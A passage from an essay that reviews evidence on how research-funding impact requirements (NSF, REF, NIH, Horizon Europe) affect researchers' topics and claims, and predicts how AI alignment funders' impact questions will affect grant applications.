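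Researchers can also drop add-ons without harming the research. A chemist whose school workshop falls through can still finish her experiments, whereas a team that gives up on supplying clean water has to abandon the purpose of its water filter. *From intent to impact* compared a representative sample of NSF abstracts with project outcome reports from 2014 to 2017, and found significantly fewer broader impacts in the reports than in the abstracts. Only impacts that served advantaged groups increased. The study does not conclude that researchers were dishonest, and some impacts may have gone unreported.

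### What researchers say

Some researchers say impact requirements changed their work. *Interrogate your reasons for engaging in impact* (Reed and Chubb, 2018) draws on Chubb's 51 interviews with British and Australian academics. Some interviewees said that in their proposals they now prioritized questions that might generate impact, though these rarely pushed the boundaries of their disciplines. A British psychologist said, "I'm doing shit research because I thought that's what they wanted." A mathematician felt forced "a bit" toward "more shallow and more directly applicable research".

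The psychologist may have misunderstood what the funders wanted. Reed and Chubb point out that excellence had always counted for more than impact, and interviewees who had worked as reviewers were especially clear that researchers could still pursue their own agendas. A requirement can therefore change what researchers study if they overestimate how much it matters, even if it has little effect on who gets funded.

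These interviews do not show how many researchers changed direction. Most took place before the first REF, so they also reflect fears about a system that was still new. Reed and Chubb themselves say there is little more than anecdotal evidence that impact significantly skews funding decisions, and even less that it lowers the quality of research.

They also describe a way for requirements to backfire. A reward for helping the public may replace a researcher's original desire to do so, and the researcher may then stop trying after a poor impact rating. This is plausible, but the interviews don't show that it happened.

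Research England, the agency that manages the REF, commissioned *The Real-Time REF Review* (Weinstein, Wilsdon and colleagues, 2019), which surveyed 598 academics at four universities in 2018. Of these, 15% said they had been asked to change the focus of their research to accommodate the REF. The review also interviewed 21 managers who worked on the REF. None was confident that the REF led people to do different research, though managers suggested that it might "focus minds" on particular projects.

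Manville, d'Angelo and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding perceptions of the Research Excellence Framework among UK researchers*, collected the views of 3,080 researchers between October 2020 and January 2021, nearly all through a national survey. About 15% said their departments had told them to change their research agenda to fit the REF better. On average, they considered this harmful.

Survey respondents also rated how much the REF had decreased or increased various qualities of research, from −3 (greatly decreased) through 0 (no influence) to 3 (greatly increased). Two of these qualities were novelty, which included "blue sky" research with unpredictable outcomes, and authenticity, which meant that research reflected researchers' own intellectual interests.

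| Average answer | Research community | Own research |
|---|---|---|
| Public relevance | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.79 | −0.48 |
| Authenticity | −0.75 | −0.25 |

For most of the qualities in the survey, respondents most often said that the REF had no substantial influence on their own research. But a small average can reflect a large effect on a minority. An average of −0.48 would also result if 16% of people answered −3 and everyone else answered 0.

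Researchers thought that the REF had affected their colleagues more than themselves. Some may have been reluctant to admit changing their own work for the assessment, but their answers about themselves and about their colleagues can also both be accurate. If three people in a department of 20 change direction, the other 17 can truthfully report that they did not change but saw others do so. The REF could easily produce this pattern because a department needs only a few impact case studies.

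These surveys are better evidence about the REF as a whole than about its impact requirement. Publications count for more than impact, so a department that told a historian to change her agenda may simply have wanted articles in more prestigious journals. The increase in public relevance is more likely to come from the impact requirement, but it was small. Some of it may be relabeling, since a researcher who has spent a week writing about the uses of her work may come to see the same work as more relevant.

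Some focus group participants told Manville and colleagues that the REF favoured applied, short-term work over riskier research. Others said that case studies had helped them plan for impact early. People with strong views may have been more likely to take part, and research-intensive universities were underrepresented. Still, over 85% of survey respondents thought the REF had increased game playing in the research community. The survey's examples of game playing were staff recruitment and embellished impact. That many people could have noticed game playing even if far fewer had changed their research.

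Brauer, Dymitrow and colleagues (2021) argue in *What is the research impact of (the ideal of) scientific truth?* that rewarding impact favours research that suits outside interests, and they ask what happens to findings that contradict those interests. A researcher who shows that a popular government program doesn't work may struggle to find an official willing to confirm her impact. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't test whether researchers now avoid such topics.

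### What changing words in abstracts can show

In *Increasing Politicization and Homogeneity in Scientific Funding* (2021), Leif Rasmussen, a doctoral student in computer science at Northwestern University, counted the abstracts of successful NSF proposals that contained at least one of seven terms: "equity", "diversity", "inclusion", "gender", "marginalize", "underrepresented" or "disparity". The share rose from 2.9% in 1990 to 30.4% in 2020, according to Marginal Revolution's *Increased politicization and homogeneity in NSF grants* (2021), a blog post about the study. In mathematics and the physical sciences, it rose from 0.9% to 22.6%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Government science grants increasingly promote ‘woke’ ideas, study finds*.

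Rasmussen concluded that science funding had become politicized and that the ideas it supported had become less diverse. Leiter Reports' *Changes in projects funded by the National Science Foundation since 1990* (2021), a post on a philosophy blog, accepted the trend but called his use of "politicized" ideologically tendentious. *Keyword Newspeak*, a preprint that tracked diversity-related terms in NSF-funded research from 1988 to 2024, also found a steady rise in their use, which it attributed to researchers' growing commitment to inclusive values.

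The counts don't establish either explanation. Researchers may have used these words only because the NSF asked about participation by underrepresented groups. A researcher quoted in Times Higher Education's *Trump’s anti-DEI research witch-hunt ‘absurd’ and ‘immoral’* pointed out that Congress told the agency in 1980 to broaden participation. A physicist can study the same particles as before and add a sentence about recruiting students. The large rise in mathematics and the physical sciences makes this explanation more likely, because few projects in those fields could be about gender or equity.

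Some of the rise in diversity terms may reflect changes in public abstracts rather than in proposals. The abstracts often left out broader impacts that researchers had proposed, so counts would rise if researchers later included more of them.

The terms can also have other meanings. An ecologist may study the diversity of beetles, and a geologist may study inclusions, which are materials trapped inside minerals. These other meanings became part of a political dispute when the Senate Commerce Committee counted NSF awards that it associated with diversity, equity and inclusion. House Science Committee Democrats' *Defending Hidden Figures* replied that the committee often misunderstood simple scientific terms. Such mistakes can seriously inflate a count for one period, but they are a weaker explanation for Rasmussen's tenfold increase, because geologists were already writing about inclusions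 in 1990.

Rasmussen's conclusion that ideas have become less diverse has a similar problem. If a chemist and an astronomer both add a standard sentence about recruiting students, their abstracts become more alike even though their research is no more similar than before.

The trend has recently reversed. The Washington Free Beacon's *Share of NSF Grants With DEI Language Reaches Lowest Point Since 2001* reports that the share of NSF abstracts with DEI terms fell to about its 2001 level, according to DeepAudit's AI analysis of abstracts from 1990 to 2025. Some of this fall may reflect changes in the work the NSF supported, since its priorities changed in 2025. But researchers may also have removed the words from proposals for the same work.

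A study of NIH grants comes much closer to separating changes in wording from changes in research. BMJ Group's *Diversity language in US medical research agency grants declined 25% since 2024* describes an analysis of 17,701 grants. For 1,967 of them, researchers compared each grant's 2024 and 2025 abstracts. Diversity-related words disappeared at ten times the rate of other words used for comparison. Most of this was probably relabeling, with scientists removing words that might attract the government's attention, because so many ongoing projects are unlikely to have changed subject within a year. Some investigators may also have changed their plans.

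The NIH study measures a reaction to political pressure, so it can't show how scientists responded to the NSF's criterion. It does show that a large change in wording is weak evidence of a change in research. Researchers studying the NSF could learn more by separating the scientific part of each abstract from the part on broader impacts. If the terms became more common only in the part on broader impacts, scientists probably added activities or changed how they described them. If the terms also became more common in the scientific part, researchers would then need to check the methods and resulting papers for a change of topic.

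### How much money it takes to change a topic

Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard, has estimated how much money it takes to move scientists to a different topic. He studied NIH calls for research on particular subjects, such as therapies for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. In *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), a post on the LSE blog, he writes that the agency sets aside roughly $2–3 million for each relatively narrow topic.

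Some scientists already work on the subject of a funding call, while others would have to change direction to apply. *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, an article from the American Council on Science and Health, explains that Myers used data from 2002 to 2009 and measured how far scientists were from a call's subject by comparing its wording with their earlier abstracts. If scientists change direction easily, a little extra money should attract applicants whose past work is far from the topic. If changing direction is hard, most applicants will already work close to it.

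Myers (2020) concludes in *The Elasticity of Science* that getting a scientist to work on even marginally different topics takes a substantial amount of money. According to the abstract of his earlier working paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. Myers calls a difference of this size qualitatively small.

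An impact statement creates a much smaller incentive. Suppose a more useful topic would raise an applicant's chance of winning a grant worth $200,000 a year from 20% to 25%. The expected gain is 5% of $200,000, or $10,000 a year, 1% of the amount in Myers's working paper. The applicant might also get most of this gain by keeping the old topic and writing a better page about its uses.

The comparison is rough, and a requirement could have more influence than it suggests. The scientists Myers studied could ignore a call and apply for an ordinary NIH grant on a topic of their choice. Researchers have less freedom if every available funder rewards the same kind of impact, and they may change topic for much less than $1 million if they would otherwise have to close their laboratory. Choosing a nearer application for the same work may also be easier than the kind of move Myers measured. Doctoral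 students who haven't yet chosen a field have little to give up, so a lasting requirement might change a discipline slowly as new people enter it.

On the other hand, Myers may have underestimated the cost of getting scientists to change what they study. A scientist could relabel an existing project to fit a call for proposals on a distant topic. If distance is measured from earlier work, that scientist would seem willing to change direction even though the research had stayed the same.

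Paying scientists to change topics can be worthwhile even when it is expensive. Myers found that targeted calls attracted more productive scientists, whose extra output might more than make up for the added cost. A funder with a strong reason to support research on childhood brain tumours would therefore do better to fund it directly than to ask every biologist to write a paragraph about patients.

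### Which systems probably changed research

Pathways to Impact probably led few researchers to change what they studied, because applicants could usually rewrite an inadequate plan. But some of Chubb's interviewees said they had changed direction, so it probably had some effect, especially on researchers who overestimated how much the plan counted.

The NSF's Broader Impacts criterion probably had little effect on research topics for most of its history. Applicants could satisfy it with training or outreach, or by claiming a use for their research without saying how it would reach users, as many in Roberts's sample did. The National Academy of Public Administration saw no striking change in funded projects, though its comparison was too small and too early to rule out a gradual shift. The NSF's decision in 2025 to stop funding certain topics gave scientists a much stronger incentive to change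 what they studied, because they could not make those topics eligible by adding a workshop.

**Australia's National Interest Test** gave applicants similar room to relabel their work or promise training. The ministers' refusals threatened some humanities scholars more seriously, and those scholars could reduce their risk by avoiding sensitive subjects. It is reasonable to suspect that some did, but confirming it would require evidence about the proposals they decided not to write.

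The REF probably changed what a minority of British researchers studied. Two surveys found that about 15% had been asked or told to change their research, and a highly rated case study is valuable enough to matter to a university. But some of those instructions probably concerned publications rather than impact, and some researchers may have ignored them. Universities can also improve their results by hiring people who already do useful work, which changes what one university studies without changing the country's research as a whole.

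Horizon Europe almost certainly affects which projects go ahead, because officials choose the topics and a low impact score can make a proposal fail. It is less clear how many researchers change direction to apply. Myers's results suggest that many applicants already worked on something close to the topic. The calls may influence which existing ideas get funded more than which ideas researchers have.

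ARPA-E and DARPA can steer research within their programs more directly, because their officials set technical targets and can stop paying teams that miss them. The scientists may have studied the same subjects without the program, since a battery program mostly attracts people who already work on batteries. But a chemist who accepted the money and went back to studying gases in porous crystals would have trouble showing progress toward the targets in her next quarterly report.

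## What the record predicts for funders of AI alignment research

Funders of AI alignment research let applicants propose their own projects, as the NSF does. But like DARPA, they often publish a list of problems they want solved and stay in touch with the people they fund. Most also want applicants to explain how their work will reduce the risks from advanced AI.

### What alignment funders ask

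The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made small, early grants to reduce catastrophic risks, in recent years mostly risks from AI. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (Lundin, 2026) reports more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000 each. In *Grant applications and grand narratives* (2023), an applicant named Elizabeth reports that the LTFF's form asked what impact a project would "have on the world". Applicants also had to state their goal, say how they would know if they had achieved it, and describe the path to impact. Lightspeed Grants used the same question. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) asked organizations to explain their plan for improving humanity's long-term prospects.

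The LTFF's managers announced its closure in August 2026, and EA Funds, the organization behind it, launched the Transformative AI Fund in its place. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (Parikh 2026), much of the LTFF's remaining money will go through Lightcone Commons, a new platform where evaluators rank projects and donors decide how much to rely on each evaluator.

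*Request for Proposals* (2025), from the large philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), offered roughly $40 million for technical AI safety research in 21 areas. Applicants first submitted an expression of interest of only 300 words. The call's two motivations were to keep AI agents of nearly human ability under control and to find safety techniques that would still work on far more capable systems. The funder had therefore already written much of the theory of impact itself, though staff might ask applicants to connect their proposals to these motivations.

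Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for research and other projects on AI governance closed in January 2026 and listed "theory of change" first among its criteria. A project needed a plausible strategy for making a global catastrophe from AI less likely or less severe, and that strategy had to justify the activities in the budget.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, leads the Alignment Project, a fund with public, corporate and philanthropic backers. Its first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability to deliver. An actionable proposal should outline "pathways for impact", including how the findings will reach people who could apply them. Applicants had to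 pass all five criteria, but the first form had no separate question about pathways, so they had to describe them in a 500-word problem statement or a 500-word list of deliverables.

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) is more relaxed. Its managers say in *Our grantmaking process* that they are most excited by a clear theory of change but will fund a sufficiently good project even if the case for its impact is vague.

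| Funder | Who judges the answer | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| LTFF, until 2026 | Managers who mostly spent their working time on AI safety or related projects | Its successor promises quarterly reports with an impact assessment |
| Coefficient Giving, governance call | Staff, sometimes with outside advisers, then one grant investigator | Staff typically consider a renewal after one or two years, when they have more evidence |
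| UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) | Research Sponsors (AISI's own experts), then an independent panel | AISI pays monthly in arrears against milestones and checks the final report against the agreed outcomes |
| ARM Fund | One manager scores the proposal from −5 to +5, then others add scores | The published process ends when the grantee has signed the paperwork |

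AISI has the firmest check, but it happens when the project ends. A team can deliver the agreed code and papers before anyone knows whether an AI developer will use them. No alignment funder appears to have published a comparison of what its grantees said about impact with what happened afterwards.

### Two earlier trials in AI research

AI researchers have written impact statements before. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, required every paper to have a statement of its broader impact, including ethical aspects and future consequences for society. Authors who thought this did not apply to their work could say so. In 2021 the organizers replaced the requirement with a checklist.

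Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read a sample of 300 statements and found that authors differed in how specific they were and how much uncertainty they expressed. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all the conference's papers. They concluded that such a requirement needs the right incentives, clear guidance, and open discussion of what authors write. By then, NSF applicants had been complaining about unclear guidance for two decades.

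Researchers wrote their NeurIPS statements after finishing the research, so the statements could do little to change it. Under Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, by contrast, researchers could not receive money from participating grant programs until they had described their project's risks to society and committed to ways of reducing them. A faculty panel from several disciplines discussed the statement with them and could ask for changes.

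*Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) evaluated the first year of Stanford's review with a large AI grant program. Of the researchers surveyed, 58% felt that the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. The margin of error runs from 37% to 77%, which implies only about 26 answers. The answers were also self-reported, and Stanford had no comparison group. But a majority reporting a change of design is still a better result than most impact requirements have produced, most likely because somebody replied to what the researchers wrote.

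Both trials were mainly about the consequences and risks of AI research, whereas alignment funders mainly want to know how a project will help. The trials are therefore a better guide to how researchers respond to a compulsory question than to how much they exaggerate benefits.

### Five predictions

The record of public science funders supports five predictions about alignment funding. The confidence levels are rough judgments.

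Impact answers from alignment applicants may end in the same stock phrases, because the applicants share one final goal and funders supply the words for it. One applicant may study how to monitor a model's internal activity and another how models deceive their evaluators. Both can end by saying the work will help keep powerful AI under human control, and both may be right. A funder could check for boilerplate by asking researchers to match ten impact answers to their technical plans, all from the same research area. Guessing would get one right on average. If the researchers see only the last sentence of each answer, they will very likely match fewer than half (90% confidence). If they see the whole answer, that confidence falls to 60%, because applicants who expect an expert reader have more reason to be specific about the steps between their research and the final goal.

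Elizabeth describes being tempted to inflate her claims in grant applications. She wanted to give nutrition tests to vegans in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. She thought it was a good project, but it felt "small and sad" next to a question about the world, and she felt an urge to make things up. In a later application, for a literature review on stimulants, she found herself adding a testing protocol that she didn't want to develop, but she removed it before submitting. This is one person's account, though a former grantmaker at Arnold Ventures, a large philanthropy, replied that such questions select for people who are good at "bullshitting".

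Applicants gain by exaggerating their expected impact, as with most claims that nobody checks, and they are rarely penalized later. Alignment funders also look for rare, very large successes, which makes exaggeration harder to spot. EA Funds' *Grantmaking approach* compares a 1% chance of $100,000 with a 50% chance of $2,000, which are both worth $1,000 on average. An applicant who honestly describes a project as the first kind of bet will still fail 99 times in 100.

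A funder could avoid this problem by asking each applicant for a median forecast, meaning a result the project is as likely to exceed as to miss. If applicants are honest and well informed, about half should beat their forecasts. If only 10 of 40 do, the group was too optimistic, though nobody can tell which individuals exaggerated and which were unlucky. Most groups of grantees would probably fall clearly short of half (about 75% confidence). Some of that shortfall would come from sincere optimism, so to measure deliberate exaggeration, the funder would also need an anonymous survey.

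There is about an 85% chance that more than half of the applicants who move into alignment from other fields choose their project first and then connect it to AI risk. Changing topic is expensive, as Myers found at the NIH, while connecting an existing method to a funder's goal takes an afternoon. Open Philanthropy's list of 21 areas made this easier, since most machine learning researchers could find one close to what they already did. If an applicant's earlier papers have the same methods and collaborators, but the connection to AI risk first appears in the application, the applicant probably chose the project first.

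This matters less than it sounds, because a project chosen out of curiosity may still be useful. Elizabeth argues convincingly that people who care about a task for its own sake often do it best. A friend of hers who enjoyed organizing communities struggled to apply for money because it felt bad to justify the work as a way to save humanity. A funder that rejected everyone who justified a project after choosing it would lose people like this friend, while still funding applicants who were better at hiding it.

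**Impact statements will probably have little effect on alignment awards.** The funder's own opinion of a project's impact probably decides many of these grants. An expert who knows why monitoring a model's internal activity might matter does not need the applicant to explain it, and one who thinks it useless is unlikely to be persuaded by 200 words. Reviewers are also short of time. AISI allowed about a week between the deadline for expressions of interest and the first results, and *Announcing the Q1 2025 Long-Term Future Fund grant round* mentions the fund's "limited evaluator attention". A funder would confirm the prediction by finding that removing the written answers changed fewer than one award in ten. Confidence is only about 65%, because ARPA-E's reviewers had a similarly clear mission and their impact scores predicted selection as well as their technical scores did.

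By rewriting the summary, a researcher could move some projects out of a topic that Open Philanthropy held to a higher bar. Open Philanthropy marked such topics with a dagger and its favourites with a star, and it advised undecided applicants to avoid the dagger topics. One dagger topic was new model designs that are easier to understand, especially designs that make a model reason in natural language. An unmarked topic was training models that are weak without written reasoning but strong with it, and some projects could fit either description.

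Separate funding tracks can create the same incentive to relabel proposals. SFF's 2026 main round has tracks for freedom and fairness, but its organizers consider every guaranteed eligible application in all tracks, according to *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. Applicants therefore have less reason to adjust their proposals than in SFF's themed rounds, which each require a supplemental application. Evidence of relabeling would be successive proposals from the same applicants in which the key terms changed more than the models, data and experiments. Relabeling is probably common (about 70% confidence).

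Most relabeling wastes some money at worst, but if researchers relabel work that makes AI more capable as safety research, a funder that supports it could increase the risk it is trying to reduce. The ARM Fund's managers try to screen out research that could speed up AI progress significantly and research that companies could use to make dangerous AI look safe.

### What happened to the theories for interpretability

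Interpretability research tries to explain an AI system's behaviour from its internal workings. Its supporters have published their theories of impact, so their predictions can be roughly tested. In *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022), Neel Nanda, who went on to lead an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, listed many ways the field might help, such as auditing a model for deception and predicting what future systems will do. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie replied a year later with *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*.

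The length of Nanda's list fits the prediction about existing agendas, because a researcher could run the same experiment and cite almost any item on it. But it isn't strong evidence, because a general-purpose tool does have many uses and an honest supporter would list them.

In March 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results for sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for separating a model's internal activity into features that people can understand. A much simpler method was better at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and the team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. That December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described the team's shift away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models and toward problems on which it could measure progress with concrete tasks.

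The theories of impact had been public for three years by then, and critics had argued with them at length. The team changed its priorities largely because of a comparison with a simpler method on a useful task. That comparison is close to what a researcher would need to answer two of the Heilmeier questions, how people do something now and what test would show success. The theories still had some use, because the team needed some idea of what the tool was for before it could choose a task to test it on.

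The episode provides little evidence about inflated claims or awards. The theories appeared in public posts where readers could reply, and DeepMind pays its own researchers, so they had less to gain from a persuasive paragraph than a grant applicant does.

Open Philanthropy had reached a similar view by its 2025 call, where it noted that real-world uses of interpretability were limited and that it had rarely outperformed methods that ignore a model's internals. It therefore highlighted research that applied interpretability to realistic tasks and offered to fund benchmarks for comparing methods. This probably steers a field more effectively than asking each applicant to defend interpretability again.

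### How alignment funding differs

Alignment funders have several advantages over the NSF, though most of them come with a cost.

Impact is easier to judge when a funder has one goal, because alignment reviewers, unlike an NSF panel, can ask roughly the same question about every proposal. But every applicant will answer that their work serves that goal. If reviewers accept that claim, the answers vary less and so have less influence on funding decisions.

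The readers also know the subject. One of Coefficient Giving's program officers for technical AI safety was previously a research scientist at Apollo Research, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. Experts are harder to fool with a false technical claim, but they may share the applicant's assumptions, like the NSF reviewers who took the relevance of their own field for granted. Parikh adds that full-time grantmakers rarely understand any area deeply without many years of experience, because they spend so little time doing the work themselves. The LTFF addressed this by relying on part-time managers. Its successor has chosen a full-time team, which should reply faster but may lose some of that expertise.

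Alignment is a small field, so an applicant who misleads one funder may get a bad reputation with the others. This risk should restrain exaggeration more than it does at the NSF. But a commenter on Parikh's post expected many of the people who receive money to be friends or former colleagues of those who allocate it. A reviewer who knows the applicant may accept a vague answer that they would reject from a stranger. Elizabeth won one grant with little more than the claim that her project would improve how effective altruists reason. She felt able to stop there because she knew the judges, and because the funder had promised to ask if it had questions. Applicants from outside the field would not have known they could stop there, although AISI and Open Philanthropy both say they want such applicants.

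Short projects allow earlier checks. The Alignment Project recommends that projects last 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 months if AISI pays for them directly. Within a couple of years, a funder can find out whether a technique still works on newer models and whether any developer has adopted it. The funder still can't observe accidents that the technique prevented. Adoption would be a useful sign of impact but not a measure of it, because a developer might adopt a technique that makes no difference.

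The greatest difference is probably the amount of contact between funder and applicant. At AISI, a Research Sponsor spends three or four weeks helping shortlisted applicants improve their proposals, and typically talks to grantees every month after the award. A sponsor can ask which developer would use a result and whether anyone there has agreed to try it. Such questions should discourage claims about things that applicants don't know or control. The sponsor's help may also make proposals more alike, as experienced advisers do for EU applicants. AISI keeps sponsors off the final panel to avoid advocacy bias, but the panel still reads proposals that a colleague has helped to improve.

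These differences should reduce inflated claims more than they reduce boilerplate. A monthly call can expose a false promise, but it gives an applicant little reason to write anything original about why misaligned AI would be bad.

### The case for asking

A funder that exists only to reduce risks from AI can't choose projects on scientific merit alone, as the European Research Council can. Two machine learning projects may be equally original and well designed while only one is relevant to safety. Someone has to judge that relevance, and the applicant may know something the funder doesn't, such as that a developer has asked for the result.

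Some applicants haven't thought about their path to impact at all. In his advice to applicants to the EA Infrastructure Fund, another part of EA Funds, Barnes gave an unclear theory of change as an example of a non-obvious mistake. He wrote that he very rarely thinks an applicant "has thought about their path to impact too much". His view deserves some weight because he sees the applications, but a grantmaker who reads such answers all day may overestimate how much they reveal.

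The question can also reveal possible harms. Alignment funders, unlike most science funders, can't assume that a failed project will do little more than waste money. In its governance call, Coefficient Giving asks whether applicants have identified the main ways a project could go wrong or do damage. The Stanford review suggests that researchers will sometimes change a project in response to such questions if a panel discusses the answer with them. Applicants have an obvious reason to play down the risks, but a missing or careless answer would at least show a reviewer what to ask about further.

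Finally, an application can take little time to write. EA Funds' *Get funding for your high-impact project* tells applicants that they can apply in less than an hour. Coefficient Giving suggested spending no more than an hour on the first stage of its governance call and expected a full proposal to take two to six hours, a small fraction of the time an NSF proposal takes.

Much of the harm that Elizabeth describes comes from the wording, and several of her suggestions would be easy to adopt. She suggests, for example, that funders publish a list of intermediate goals, such as making AI safety researchers more productive, and ask applicants to argue only that their work serves one of them. The funder would explain once why each goal reduces risk, instead of reading the same explanation in every application. She admits that applicants might serve the wording of a goal rather than its purpose,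 but a reader can check for that more easily than for an exaggerated chance of saving the world.

She also suggests asking applicants for the outcomes at the 5th, 50th, 99th and 99.9th percentiles. This would distinguish the two bets in EA Funds' example. An honest applicant with a 1% chance of $100,000 would give zero for the median and $100,000 for the 99.9th percentile, while one with an even chance of $2,000 would give no figure above $2,000. A single claim about impact wouldn't show this difference, and an applicant who has to state a median can't present the best case as the expected one.

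### The cost of a changed award

A funder can measure whether its impact question affects who gets money. Suppose it has 60 applications and enough money for 15. It could have reviewers rank the proposals with and without the impact answers, then compare the two top-15 lists. If one award changes and each answer took five hours to write, applicants spent 60 × 5 = 300 hours on answers that changed one award.

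The comparison needs a control, because two groups of reviewers would disagree even if they read the same text. The funder could use three similar groups:

| Group | Sees the impact answers? | Awards that differ from group A's |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | – |
| B | No | 3 |
| C | Yes | 4 |

Groups A and B disagree about three awards for reasons unrelated to the answers, so only the fourth change in group C is likely to be due to the answers. Without group B, the funder would attribute all four changes to the answers and calculate that each one took 75 hours. Even with group B, a difference of one award in a single round could easily be chance, so the funder should average several rounds before deciding whether to keep the question. Lightcone Commons would be a convenient place to try this, because its evaluators already submit rankings and it plans a round roughly every three months.

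Whether 300 hours is too much depends on the size of the grants. At £50 an hour, the answers cost £15,000. The Alignment Project's awards average about £450,000, so if a typical project is worth what it costs, replacing one project with another justifies the expense when the new one is just over 3% better. For grants of the LTFF's average size, 300 hours at $50 an hour would cost about 35% of a grant, so the new project would have to be about 35% better. If each applicant spent only 15 minutes on the answer, the cost would fall to $750, or less than 2% of a grant. Funders of small projects should therefore ask for a few sentences at most.

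The answers could also change an award for the worse. To check whether they had improved the choice, the funder could support both the project they moved into the top 15 and the one they pushed out. Two years later, judges who didn't know which project the answers had favoured would decide which had been more useful. At one pair every three months, collecting 20 pairs would take five years, though several funders could pool their pairs and finish sooner. The favoured projects would need to win at least 15 of the 20 comparisons before chance became an unlikely explanation.

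Rankings can't show how the impact question affects people before they apply. Trying and failing to describe a path to impact can lead a researcher to pick a better project, but the question can also discourage someone with a good, modest project from applying. Reviewers see neither the abandoned idea nor the missing application. A funder could measure both effects by showing the question to a random half of the people who open its form, then comparing how many in each half apply and how good their projects are.
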